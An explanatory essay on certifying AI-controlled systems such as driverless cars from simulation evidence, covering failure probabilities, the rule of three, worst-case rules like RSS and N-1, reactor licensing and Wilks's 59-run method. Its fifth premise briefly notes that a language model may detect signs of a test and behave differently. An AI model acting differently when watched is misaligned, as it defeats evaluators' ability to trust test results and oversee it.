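# Certifying the safety margins of AI systems from simulation evidence alone

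## What a simulation-only certificate claims

An AI system that steers a car, flies a drone or sets the dose of a drug can hurt people when it fails, so somebody has to judge before release whether it will fail rarely enough. The evidence comes from analysis of the design, trials in the real world and simulation. A simulator is a program that computes how the system and its surroundings behave together, so a developer can test the system in thousands of emergencies without causing real damage. A simulation-only certificate is a declaration that a system is safe to use, based only on its having stayed within its limits across many simulated conditions.

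Simulation has this role partly because there are few alternatives. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers systems in which software controls something physical. It is often infeasible to prove mathematically that a large system of this kind withstands every disturbance, and real-world testing during development can be too dangerous. The remaining option is to treat the system as a black box, feeding it simulated situations and observing how it behaves.

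### One car following another

A small example illustrates most of the vocabulary. A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 30 metres behind another car at the same speed. A learned controller, meaning a neural network trained on driving data, decides when and how hard to brake. The car in front brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres. The controller reacts after half a second, during which its car travels 10 metres. It then brakes equally hard, and its car stops after another 33.3 metres, 20 metres behind the other car.

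Those 20 metres are the safety margin, which is the distance between the state a system reaches and the limit at which it fails, measured in the unit of that limit. Here the limit is contact between the cars, so the margin is the smallest gap during the run. Suppose that worn tyres on a wet road limit the following car's braking to 4 m/s², while the car in front can still brake at 6 m/s². The following car then needs 50 metres to stop after its reaction time, and the margin shrinks to 3.3 metres. If the following car can brake at only 3 m/s², the cars collide.

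When the limit is more complicated than a gap, engineers write it as a formula about the whole run. Corso and colleagues give the rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. From such a formula one can compute a number they call robustness, which is large when the run never came near a violation, small when it came close, and negative when a violation happened. In the car-following example, robustness is the smallest gap. They also warn that when a formula mixes several quantities, the one with the largest numbers can dominate, so a margin that combines feet and degrees deserves some suspicion.

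The operating conditions are the situations in which a system is approved to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. In driving, they are usually called the operational design domain, or ODD. The operational profile adds how often each condition will occur in actual use, written as a probability distribution. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes the ODD as an operational profile without the distribution.

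The failure probability is the chance that the system fails in one trial drawn from the profile. Defining it requires deciding what a trial is and what counts as failure. For the car, a trial could be one occasion on which the vehicle ahead brakes hard, and failure could be contact. Zhao and colleagues leave the choice open and allow a near miss to count, so an assessor who wants a stricter test could treat any margin under 2 metres as a failure without changing the mathematics that follows.

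### The weighted sum

Now divide the operating conditions into classes. The overall failure probability is the failure probability in each class, multiplied by how often that class occurs, and added up. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues,

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i \, Op_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the failure probability in class $i$ and $Op_i$ is the share of trials that fall in it. Here it is with three classes and invented figures for the following car:

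| Class | Share of braking events | Failure probability in the class | Contribution, per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.900 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.90 |
| Wet road | 0.099 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 |
| Ice | 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 10.00 |
| All | 1.000 | | 11.89 |

The car would hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times in a million hard-braking events. Ice makes up 0.1% of the events and 84% of the risk. A rare condition that accounts for much of the total risk is a tail state. In a colder city, where ice replaces enough dry road to make up 1% of braking events, the same controller would have about 102 collisions per million, more than eight times as many. A failure probability therefore depends on both the system and the profile, and means little if quoted without the profile.

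Published crash statistics use the same arithmetic. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, compares its cars with human drivers on its safety data page. Human drivers have 0.10 crashes that cause a serious injury or death per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to match where its own cars drive, which gives 0.21 for all its locations. Averaging the five city rates, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city, gives the same figure. A fleet that drove only in San Francisco would have a benchmark nearly twice as high.

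### Why full coverage leaves the number unknown

Developers often instead report scenario coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that their tests have exercised. Two controllers can have the same coverage but very different failure probabilities. In the three-class example, 100% coverage takes three runs, one per class. A controller with the figures in the table would pass all three about 99% of the time. If it instead crashed in half of all braking events on ice, its overall failure probability would rise from 12 to about 500 per million, but it would still pass all three runs about half the time.

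Finer classes don't fix this. Zhao and colleagues distinguish logical scenarios, which give ranges ("wet road, car ahead brakes at 2 to 8 m/s²"), from concrete scenarios, which fix every value. A range holds infinitely many values, and where to cut it into testable pieces is somewhat arbitrary. The more basic problem is that coverage records only which parts of the space of situations testers have tried, while the weighted sum depends on the failure probability inside each part and the share of real use that falls there. Zhao and colleagues accept that testers can estimate risk from tests organised by scenario, provided they explicitly include the distribution within and across classes.

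Scenario tests are still useful, mainly for finding faults, and Zhao and colleagues give a simple model of when they do this better than random tests. Suppose a single fault causes failure in a fraction $q$ of real situations, and developers who find it repair it completely. The expected failure probability is $q(1-q)^t$ after $t$ random draws from the operational profile, and $q(1-d)^t$ after $t$ directed tests that each hit the fault with probability $d$. Directed testing therefore leaves a lower expected failure probability exactly when $d$ exceeds $q$. For example, if a fault causes failure in 1 in 100,000 situations, 10,000 random trials find it with a probability of about 10%, while 10,000 directed trials with a hit rate of 1 in 1,000 find it almost certainly.

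But the faults that directed tests find may hardly matter in use. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix hundreds of these and barely change the crash rate.

### Three divided by n

The direct way to estimate a failure probability is to run trials drawn from the operational profile and count the failures. A safe system will usually have none, which puts an upper limit on the risk but does not show that it is zero.

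Let the true failure probability be $p$. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. For large $p$ that chance is tiny, so a clean record speaks against large $p$. The convention is to rule out every value for which the clean record would have had a chance below 5%. The largest surviving value solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0.$$

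For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. A thousand trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%, and a million support the claim that it is below 3 in a million.

This is a confidence bound, a limit computed from data by a method that is wrong in at most a stated share of repetitions, here 5%. The 95% describes the method: someone who applies it to many systems will set the limit too low at most one time in twenty, but cannot tell from the method whether this particular car is one of those times.

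*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. If reliability $R$ is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, the confidence in that reliability after $n$ failure-free miles is $C = 1 - R^n$, and the miles needed are $n = \ln(1-C)/\ln R$. The report's benchmark is the American road death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million, the number of miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

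The required mileage depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components, and at that level the formula gives about 64 million miles. The mileage depends far more on how rare the event is. For reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury are enough. The 275 million figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take some 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

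### How far driverless fleets have driven

These distances looked absurd in 2016, when Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years, but they look less so now. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At the end of October 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put Waymo's autonomous miles at more than 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026) gives the same total. Tesla announced only 10 million robotaxi miles in December 2026, and Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that it was unclear whether this included miles with a human supervisor.

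So one fleet has passed Kalra and Paddock's distance, but it has not met their condition that the miles be free of deaths. The Arizona newspaper report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. The driverless car may well have done nothing wrong, but the national death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must do the same. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the required distance rises to roughly 435 million miles. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant finding on fatalities, though it reports one for serious injuries, where its rate is 95% below the human benchmark.

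The bound also assumes that all $n$ trials test the same system with the same failure probability, which matters more directly for certification. Waymo pools its miles across software and hardware releases. This is normal in vehicle safety research and reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but less so for approving next month's release. Zhao and colleagues list software updates among the reasons why a constant failure rate may not hold. If a release had to build its own record from zero, the 275 million miles would take well over a year at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in March, and by then the release would be obsolete.

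This is the practical case for simulation. When its cars had driven just over one million miles with no one at the wheel, Waymo (2023) already cited tens of billions of simulated miles, which is more than even the 8.8 billion. To show that the following car fails in fewer than one in a million braking events, a developer needs 3 million runs without a failure. If one run takes a second of computing, that is 35 days on one processor or 50 minutes on a thousand, and better methods of counting failures reduce the number of runs needed. Of 3 million runs drawn from the profile, about 3,000 would fall on ice, where the controller in the table would crash about 30 times. The three runs that gave 100% coverage would almost certainly miss this problem.

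### Three different claims

"It passed in simulation" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest claim a certificate can make is that no failure was found. Corso and colleagues use the term falsification for the search for a failure, meaning a disturbance that makes the system violate its safety property. One counterexample refutes the property. A search that finds none is only as informative as it was thorough, since a cursory search can pass an unsafe system, and thoroughness is hard to quantify.

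A stronger claim is that failure is rarer than $p$. This claim comes with a confidence level and needs a probability model of the conditions, because the failure probability is an average over them. It also allows some failures. A controller that crashes in 12 of a million braking events satisfies "rarer than 20 in a million", even though it crashes in one of every hundred braking events on ice.

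The last claim is that the margin is at least $m$ in all listed conditions, and it involves no probabilities. Suppose the conditions listed for the following car are that both cars travel at 20 m/s, the gap is at least 30 metres, the reaction time is at most half a second, the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² or less, and the follower can brake at 4 m/s² or more. A shorter gap, a slower reaction, harder braking ahead or weaker braking behind can only reduce the margin, so it is enough to compute the margin with every quantity at its worst listed value. The result is 3.3 metres, and the margin is at least that large in every other listed condition. Worst-case rules in engineering have this form. The claim does not cover a road where the follower can brake at only 3 m/s², however often such roads occur.

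That shortcut worked because the reaction time was on the list. With a learned controller, it is uncertain whether the network brakes within half a second every time. It may do so for a thousand simulated vehicles and brake late for a flatbed truck at dusk. Finitely many runs leave gaps between the tested points, and closing them requires either a proof or some guarantee about how fast the margin can change from one point to the next. Corso and colleagues note that researchers can verify properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. A developer who has run a large network through a grid of conditions and writes "the margin is at least 3 metres in the approved conditions" has usually established only that it was at least 3 metres at the grid points.

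### Five premises

Suppose the developer of the following car reports 3 million simulated runs without a failure and concludes that on real roads the controller fails in fewer than one braking event in a million. The 3/n rule supports that bound only for further runs of the same simulator, and extending it to real roads requires five premises.

1. The developer has found and counted the rare failures that occur in the simulator. The runs must be independent, all with the same version of the controller, and drawn from the operational profile or reweighted to match it. Three thousand runs would not do, since a clean record of that length is compatible with one failure in a thousand.

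2. Any surrogate model agrees with the simulator. A surrogate is a cheap approximation fitted to runs of an expensive simulator and used in its place. If a detailed model of tyres and brakes takes an hour per run, the developer may fit a quick formula to 500 runs and evaluate the formula 3 million times. What comes out is the failure count of the formula. An error of half a metre is harmless when the margin is 20 metres, and near contact it can turn a collision into a pass.

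3. The simulator agrees with the world, in its mix of conditions and in its outcomes. These can go wrong separately. A simulator with perfect physics gives the wrong total if ice makes up 0.1% of its runs and 1% of actual winter driving, and one with the right weather gives the wrong total if its brakes are too good. How close the agreement has to be depends on the use. Guidance in the University of York's *2.7 Using simulation* asks for a detailed match to raw sensor data when the purpose is to test sensing, and does not ask for a detailed model of the vehicle's motion in that case.

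4. No important state is missing. Imagine a fourth row in the table for everything the simulator cannot represent, perhaps spilled diesel or a trailer with no lights. If that row covers one braking event in 10,000 and nobody knows how the controller behaves there, it could add anything from zero to 100 failures per million, against a certified total of one. Real mileage has such gaps too. The cities in Waymo's data see no appreciable snow, so neither its cars' record nor the human benchmark contains any.

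5. The system behaves in simulation as it would outside. For a braking controller this looks almost trivial, since the same network given the same inputs at the same moments computes the same outputs. It is much less trivial for a language model that can pick up signs that it is in a test and act differently because of them.

With enough computing power, a developer can check the failure count and the surrogate in simulation alone. Further runs cannot show whether the simulator matches the road, whether it lacks an important state, or whether the system will act the same outside it, because the answers depend on more than the program. Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between simulated and real failure rates into sampling errors, which shrink as data accumulate, and a bias, which remains until somebody improves the simulator.

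Missing a real hazard is also worse than reporting a false one. A simulated crash that would never happen on the road wastes some engineering time, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe a missed hazard as catastrophic. If the simulated car brakes at 6 m/s² and the real one manages only 4, then 16.7 of the 20 metres of simulated margin don't exist on the road, yet all 3 million runs can still finish without a failure.

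## Worst-case rules and failure probabilities compared

Long before they could run millions of simulations, engineers certified dangerous machines largely with worst-case rules, which cover a stated list of conditions regardless of how likely each one is. Such rules still govern aircraft structures, power grids and reactors, and researchers have proposed one for driverless cars.

### Aircraft, power grids and reactors

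Designers of a large aircraft start from the limit load, the greatest load they expect in service. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires them to multiply this by a factor of safety of 1.5. If the limit for a wing is a manoeuvre at 2.5 times the force of gravity, a common figure for airliners, the wing must be strong enough for 3.75 times. European rules contain the same factor, and SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load* adds that the structure must carry the increased load for at least three seconds without failing. The wing should therefore survive a load 40% above the limit, but the rule doesn't guarantee that it will survive one 60% above. Nor does the rule specify how often either load will occur. The factor isn't enough if designers estimate the limit load at half its true value, so the regulations require them to check their load calculations against measurements in flight, unless they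 can show that the method is reliable.

Power grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N components to keep working after the loss of any one of them. Suppose three lines supply a city and each can carry 500 MW. If one fails, the other two can deliver 1,000 MW, so the operator can plan to send at most 1,000 MW over all three, although together they could carry 1,500. The guarantee covers the loss of any one component, but not of two. Checking only single losses keeps the work manageable, since a grid of 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses and 499,500 possible pairs.

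A double loss occurred in England on 9 August 2019. After lightning struck a transmission line, a gas-fired power station and an offshore wind farm lost output almost simultaneously, along with many small generators. The grid operator reported a total loss of nearly 1,900 MW against a reserve of about 1,000 MW, which was sized for the largest single loss, and about a million customers lost power.

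For reactors, the adverse condition is a broken pipe. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* covers breaks up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the cooling system, with water escaping from both ends. In the calculated accident, the metal cladding around the fuel must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C), and the regulation also limits how much of the cladding oxidises and how much hydrogen forms. Appendix K to the regulations prescribes how to do the calculation conservatively. For example, the analyst must assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, that the fuel gives off 20% more residual heat than a 1971 standard predicts, and that one piece of safety equipment fails. The last assumption resembles N-1.

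An analysis of this kind guarantees only that the simulated reactor stays below the limit. A real reactor will be cooler than the simulated one if the deliberately unfavourable assumptions outweigh the program's errors. The assumption of a complete pipe break is also open to argument. *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements* (Weaver, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) revisits it after five decades of nuclear operation.

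### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes a worst-case rule for driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wrote it while working at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. They thought it infeasible to prove safety by mileage, and they did not expect simulated miles to help because they considered a traffic simulator as hard to validate as the driving policy itself.

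An absolute guarantee is also impossible. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and a rule against being surrounded would keep it in the parking lot. RSS promises something weaker, that a car obeying the rule will not cause a crash, given reasonable assumptions about other drivers. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the rule sets a minimum distance:

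$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is the most it may accelerate during that time, $b_{\text{own}}$ is the least it will brake afterwards, and $b_{\text{lead}}$ is the hardest the front car will brake. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, pessimistically assuming that it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

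In one example, both cars travel at 20 m/s. The following car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the following car covers 10 metres from its initial speed and 0.25 metres from accelerating. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop, and the lead car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the minimum distance between them is 40.4 metres. The 30 metres in the earlier car-following example would be too short here, because that example assumed that the lead car braked at no more than 6 m/s² and the following car did not accelerate.

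The proof that this distance prevents a rear-end crash follows the car through time, starting from a safe distance. When the distance stops being safe, the car still has just enough room to react and brake to a halt, by the definition of $d_{\min}$. It must then react and brake until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and no crash can happen in between. The same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, states the result as a theorem, with a second theorem for cars driving towards each other.

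Everything depends on the numbers that go into the formula. With speeds, response time and acceleration unchanged, it gives the following distances:

| Situation | Own braking, m/s² | Lead car's braking, m/s² | Gap needed, m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values assumed by the rule | 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| Lead car stops instantly | 4 | unlimited | 65.4 |
| Only the follower is on ice | 2 | 8 | 95.5 |
| Both cars are on ice | 2 | 2 | 20.5 |

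Of these rows, only the second is safe against any braking by the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because traffic could not flow normally if every driver treated the car in front as a stationary object. They want regulators to set the values, which would then define what one driver may assume about another. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model has to include, such as how hard a car ahead may brake, but does not set the values.

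### The same gap as a probability

Suppose that engineers measure the gap needed to avoid a crash in many hard-braking events and find that it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 25 metres and a standard deviation of 4 metres. The needed gap is usually far below the RSS gap of 40.4 metres because the car in front seldom brakes at 8 m/s² just as the follower is speeding up. The RSS gap is 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a car that always keeps it would crash in about 60 of a million such events. With a gap of 44 metres, the car would crash in one event in a million.

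The failure probability is more informative than the rule's pass or fail, but it relies on the shape of the curve far from its centre, where measurements are scarce. Under a heavier-tailed curve with the same mean and standard deviation (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), the failure probability at 40.4 metres is about 0.002, some 35 times higher than under the normal curve. A thousand measured events might not reveal the difference, because even if the heavier-tailed curve were the true one, about one such sample in eight would contain no event that needed more than 40.4 metres.

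Now suppose that in one event per thousand the follower is on an icy patch, the car ahead is on clear road, and the gap needed is the 95.5 metres in the table. All of these events end in a crash, so the failure probability rises to at least 0.001, about 17 times the original estimate. Ten more metres of gap would prevent nearly all of the 60 crashes per million events that come from ordinary braking, but none of the 1,000 that come from ice.

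The worst-case rule fails as well. A car that keeps exactly the distance RSS prescribes still crashes on the ice, because its braking there is weaker than the 4 m/s² the formula assumes as the worst case. The proof is valid but doesn't apply to this road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do say that the parameters can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. If the formula assumes that the follower brakes at 2 m/s², two cars travelling at 12 m/s need a gap of 39.5 metres, so the original gap would be enough if both had slowed to that speed. But the follower has to know about the ice before it needs to brake.

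Neither worst-case rules nor failure probabilities cover a state that nobody has included, and finding such states is a separate problem. The rule's braking assumption of 4 m/s² is explicit, so an engineer in a cold city can question it, whereas a curve fitted to summer driving does not show what is missing. However, the rule treats all violations alike. Ice and a lead car that brakes at 8.5 m/s² are both outside its assumptions, and only the probabilities show which to fix first.

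### How reactor licensing admitted realistic simulation

In September 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed operators to use realistic simulation in place of the methods prescribed in Appendix K, which dated from 1974, when knowledge of emergency cooling was poor. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (1988), research since then had confirmed that cladding temperatures in a real accident would be much lower than those methods calculated. The excess caution had placed unnecessary restrictions on some plants. The NRC's guide to the new method, *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), also criticizes the effort that staff and industry were devoting to assumptions "known to be nonphysical".

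Since then, an operator has been able to either use Appendix K or simulate the accident as realistically as possible. If it chooses the realistic simulation, it must estimate how far off the result may be and show "a high level of probability" that the temperature and the other criteria stay within the same limits as before. The guide accepts a probability of 95%, mainly for consistency with standard practice in related parts of reactor regulation.

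Much of the guide is about sources of uncertainty. Models should reproduce the average of the experimental data rather than a cautious bound on it, and comparison with experiments then shows the program's error. Most test facilities are much smaller than a power reactor and use electrically heated rods instead of nuclear fuel, so the operator has to add uncertainty for scale and for fuel behaviour. The guide also states that the true statistical distribution of the peak temperature is unknown, so operators must choose one and justify it.

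Even this route, which models the physics realistically, keeps a good deal of worst-case reasoning because the rules still prescribe the accident. The operator must look at the whole range of pipe breaks up to the largest and still assume a failure in the safety equipment. It can limit the 95% calculation to the worst break if it shows that the uncertainty for that break covers the others.

One commenter called the proposal illegal, arguing that its only purpose was to save money and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that safety factors are necessary while a plant's response is uncertain, and may shrink as that uncertainty decreases. It added that large breaks are so improbable that the choice between the two methods has little effect on public risk.

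The research had also found an error in the other direction. Many approved analyses used the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a formula for how fast hot fuel rods lose heat to the coolant. Under some conditions it overstates that loss and makes the fuel look too cool. The NRC removed it from the list of acceptable methods but let existing analyses keep it, because comparisons with realistic programs had shown that those analyses were very conservative overall. An operator loses this permission if it changes its analysis and thereby lowers the calculated peak temperature by 50 °F or more. As a similar safeguard, operators must add up the absolute sizes of all errors they find. Errors of +40 °F and −35 °F therefore count as 75 °F and require a report within 30 days, although their net effect is only 5 °F.

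Few operators hurried to switch. More than a decade after the change, the NRC noted that most evaluations still followed Appendix K.

### Fifty-nine runs

The realistic route needs a way to derive a 95% statement from a limited number of slow simulator runs. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German reactor safety institute GRS introduced such a method to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s, using a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks.

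The analyst gives each uncertain input, such as the reactor's power or the conductivity of its fuel, a probability distribution. The program then runs $N$ times, each time with a fresh random draw of all the inputs, and the analyst takes the highest peak temperature from the $N$ runs. How likely is this maximum to lie above the true 95th percentile of the program's output? A single run falls below that percentile with probability 0.95. All $N$ runs fall below it with probability $0.95^N$, and only then is the maximum too low. For 95% confidence,

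$$1 - 0.95^N \ge 0.95, \quad \text{so} \quad N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4.$$

Fifty-nine runs are therefore enough to say with 95% confidence that the highest value found is at or above the 95th percentile of the output. Engineers call this a 95/95 statement. If the highest value is also below 2,200 °F, the analysis passes. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of the output's distribution. This result is the rule of three in another form, since three divided by 59 is about 5%. For the 99th percentile, the same confidence takes 299 runs.

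The maximum of 59 runs is erratic, which Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, regard as a remarkable weakness. If an analyst repeats the procedure with 59 new independent runs, the new limit will, by symmetry, be higher than the old one half the time. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) makes the same complaint and concludes that the method is neither repeatable nor objective. The 95% confidence is still correct, because it describes the method and not a single result. The limit also tends to err on the safe side. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a normal distribution and found that the limit was on average 2.313 standard deviations above the mean, while the true 95th percentile is 1.645 above it. If calculated temperatures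 had a mean of 1,800 °F and a standard deviation of 100 °F, the limit would on average be 2,031 °F, against a true percentile of 1,965 °F.

The maximum varies widely from one set of runs to the next, which is dangerous if an operator can repeat the test and report only a passing set. Suppose exactly 5% of a program's runs exceed the limit. A set of 59 runs would then pass, with none over the limit, about one time in twenty. An operator who ran 14 sets without disclosing it would have about an even chance of getting at least one pass to show the regulator.

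Pál and Makai also point out that the formula changes when several outputs have limits. An analyst needs 93 runs to set 95/95 bounds that hold jointly for two outputs, and 124 for three. If the analyst only checks whether each run met all its limits, 59 runs are still enough, because each run then has just two possible results.

The 95/95 statement describes the program's output, not the reactor. "95% of all runs" means runs of this program with inputs drawn from the distributions the analyst chose. If the program contains a correlation that overestimates cooling, as Dougall-Rohsenow does, all 59 runs can underestimate the fuel temperature and the statement will still be correct. Operators can partly correct for this by treating each model's error as another uncertain input, if they have experiments that show how large the error is.

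The 5% applies only after a pipe has broken, because every run begins with a break, so it is not the plant's overall failure probability. If such a break happened once in 100,000 reactor-years (an invented figure) and 5% of the breaks led to overheating, the cladding would exceed its limit once in 2 million reactor-years. A car's controller isn't protected by rarity in this way, because it may face hard braking every week. For that controller, 59 clean runs show only that it crashes in fewer than 5% of hard-braking cases.

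### Designing from a sample

Wilks's formula applies to a design that already exists. Engineers often want to use the simulated cases to choose the design as well, but the design may then fit those cases better than future ones. The scenario approach addresses this risk for convex optimization problems. Calafiore and Campi set it out in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006), and Campi and Garatti proved a sharper bound in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008).

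The procedure looks like a worst-case rule. The engineer draws $N$ random situations, demands that the design work in every one of them, and picks the cheapest design that does. The result comes with a failure probability. Let $V$ be the chance that a new situation from the same distribution violates the chosen design's requirements, and let $d$ be the number of adjustable quantities in the design. Then, for any tolerated level $\epsilon$,

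$$\Pr(V > \epsilon) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}.$$

To keep this probability at or below $\beta$, it is enough to take

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right).$$

Suppose the engineer wants a following distance of the form $x_1 + x_2v + x_3v^2$, where $v$ is the speed, and looks for the three coefficients that give the smallest average gap without a crash in any sampled braking event. With $\epsilon$ = 1% and $\beta$ = 5%, the short formula gives a requirement of 1,200 events, and the exact sum gives 628. Either way, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the resulting rule will be too short in at most 1% of future events. With a single coefficient, the sum reduces to $(1-\epsilon)^N$ and the requirement falls to 299 (Wilks's number), because the engineer tunes one quantity to the sample instead of three.

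In this formula, increasing confidence requires far fewer extra events than lowering the failure probability. Lowering $\beta$ from 5% to one in a million raises the number of events needed from 1,200 to only 3,364. With $\beta$ left at 5%, lowering $\epsilon$ to one in a million raises it to about 12 million.

The theorem requires independent samples from the distribution that the system will meet in use. The optimisation must have a solution, made unique by a tie-breaking rule if necessary. It must also be convex, meaning that the cost is convex and any blend of two designs that satisfy a requirement also satisfies it. The following-distance rule meets this condition because each braking event imposes a linear inequality on the three coefficients, however complicated the relation between road, tyres and stopping distance. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem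 does not cover it. Even if it did, a network with a million weights would need about 200 million samples for the same 1% claim.

### Safety factors and the unknown

All these calculations start from a distribution. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that engineers often lack a trustworthy one. They accept that probabilistic risk analysis is good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures. But they argue that in most applications too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure, and that safety factors are indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability. They conclude that the two approaches complement each other. Hansson had taken a similar view in *Safe Design* (2006), where he included coping with possibilities that nobody can quantify among the aims of safe design.

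In the example of the following car, the simulator overstated the braking, and this error consumed 16.7 of the 20 metres of simulated margin. Requiring a 20-metre margin in simulation would have protected a developer who had never considered the brakes, whereas requiring only that the simulated cars not touch would have given no protection. The same margin would also help with a late reaction or a sensor that overestimates the gap by a few metres.

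Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, treat safety factor rules as methods for deciding with incomplete data, and think people use them partly because they are simple and partly because the decision can't wait. That explains their appeal but does not justify choosing a factor of 1.5 over 1.4. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* objects that strength and load both vary, so the ratio between them is a random quantity. A single value of that ratio has no engineering significance beyond marking the middle of a distribution, so the quantity to control is the probability of failure.

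Two structures with the same safety factor can have very different failure probabilities. Suppose each has an average strength of 150 units and faces an average load of 100, giving a factor of 1.5. Strength and load vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 for the first structure and 20 for the second. If the distributions are normal, the first fails with a probability of about 0.0002 and the second with a probability of about 0.04, nearly 200 times as high. A rule that treats them alike may waste material on one while leaving the other dangerous. The N-1 rule for power grids has the same defect, since it gives equal weight to a well-protected transformer and a line through a storm-prone forest.

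Structural engineers have responded by calibrating their factors. A code committee chooses a target reliability and works out which factors achieve it for typical structures. In the example, a target of 7 failures in 100,000, roughly what European codes aim for over 50 years in ordinary buildings, requires a factor of 1.54 for the first structure and 2.07 for the second. In practice, codes use separate factors for different loads, with a higher one for wind or traffic than for a building's own weight, which engineers can predict better. The engineer applies these factors without ever calculating a probability. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) describes such semi-probabilistic methods as daily practice.

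Calibration addresses the objection about unevenness but does less to address Doorn and Hansson's main point, because the committee can calibrate only against variation it has described. Vrouwenvelder acknowledges that the reliability approach should in principle cover every uncertainty, but that engineers still use other safety concepts alongside it, such as robustness. Some aviation rules adjust for ignorance more directly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special factors of safety* requires an additional factor for aircraft parts whose critical design values are uncertain, or that are likely to deteriorate in service or vary in manufacture.

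Both sides could cite the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation. The generous assumptions of Appendix K absorbed an error that nobody had foreseen, so no probability calculation at the time would have included it. Doorn and Hansson want a safety factor to give this kind of protection. But it took years of research and comparison with realistic simulations to establish that the assumptions were generous enough. Until then nobody knew the size of the margin, and it could as easily have been too small.

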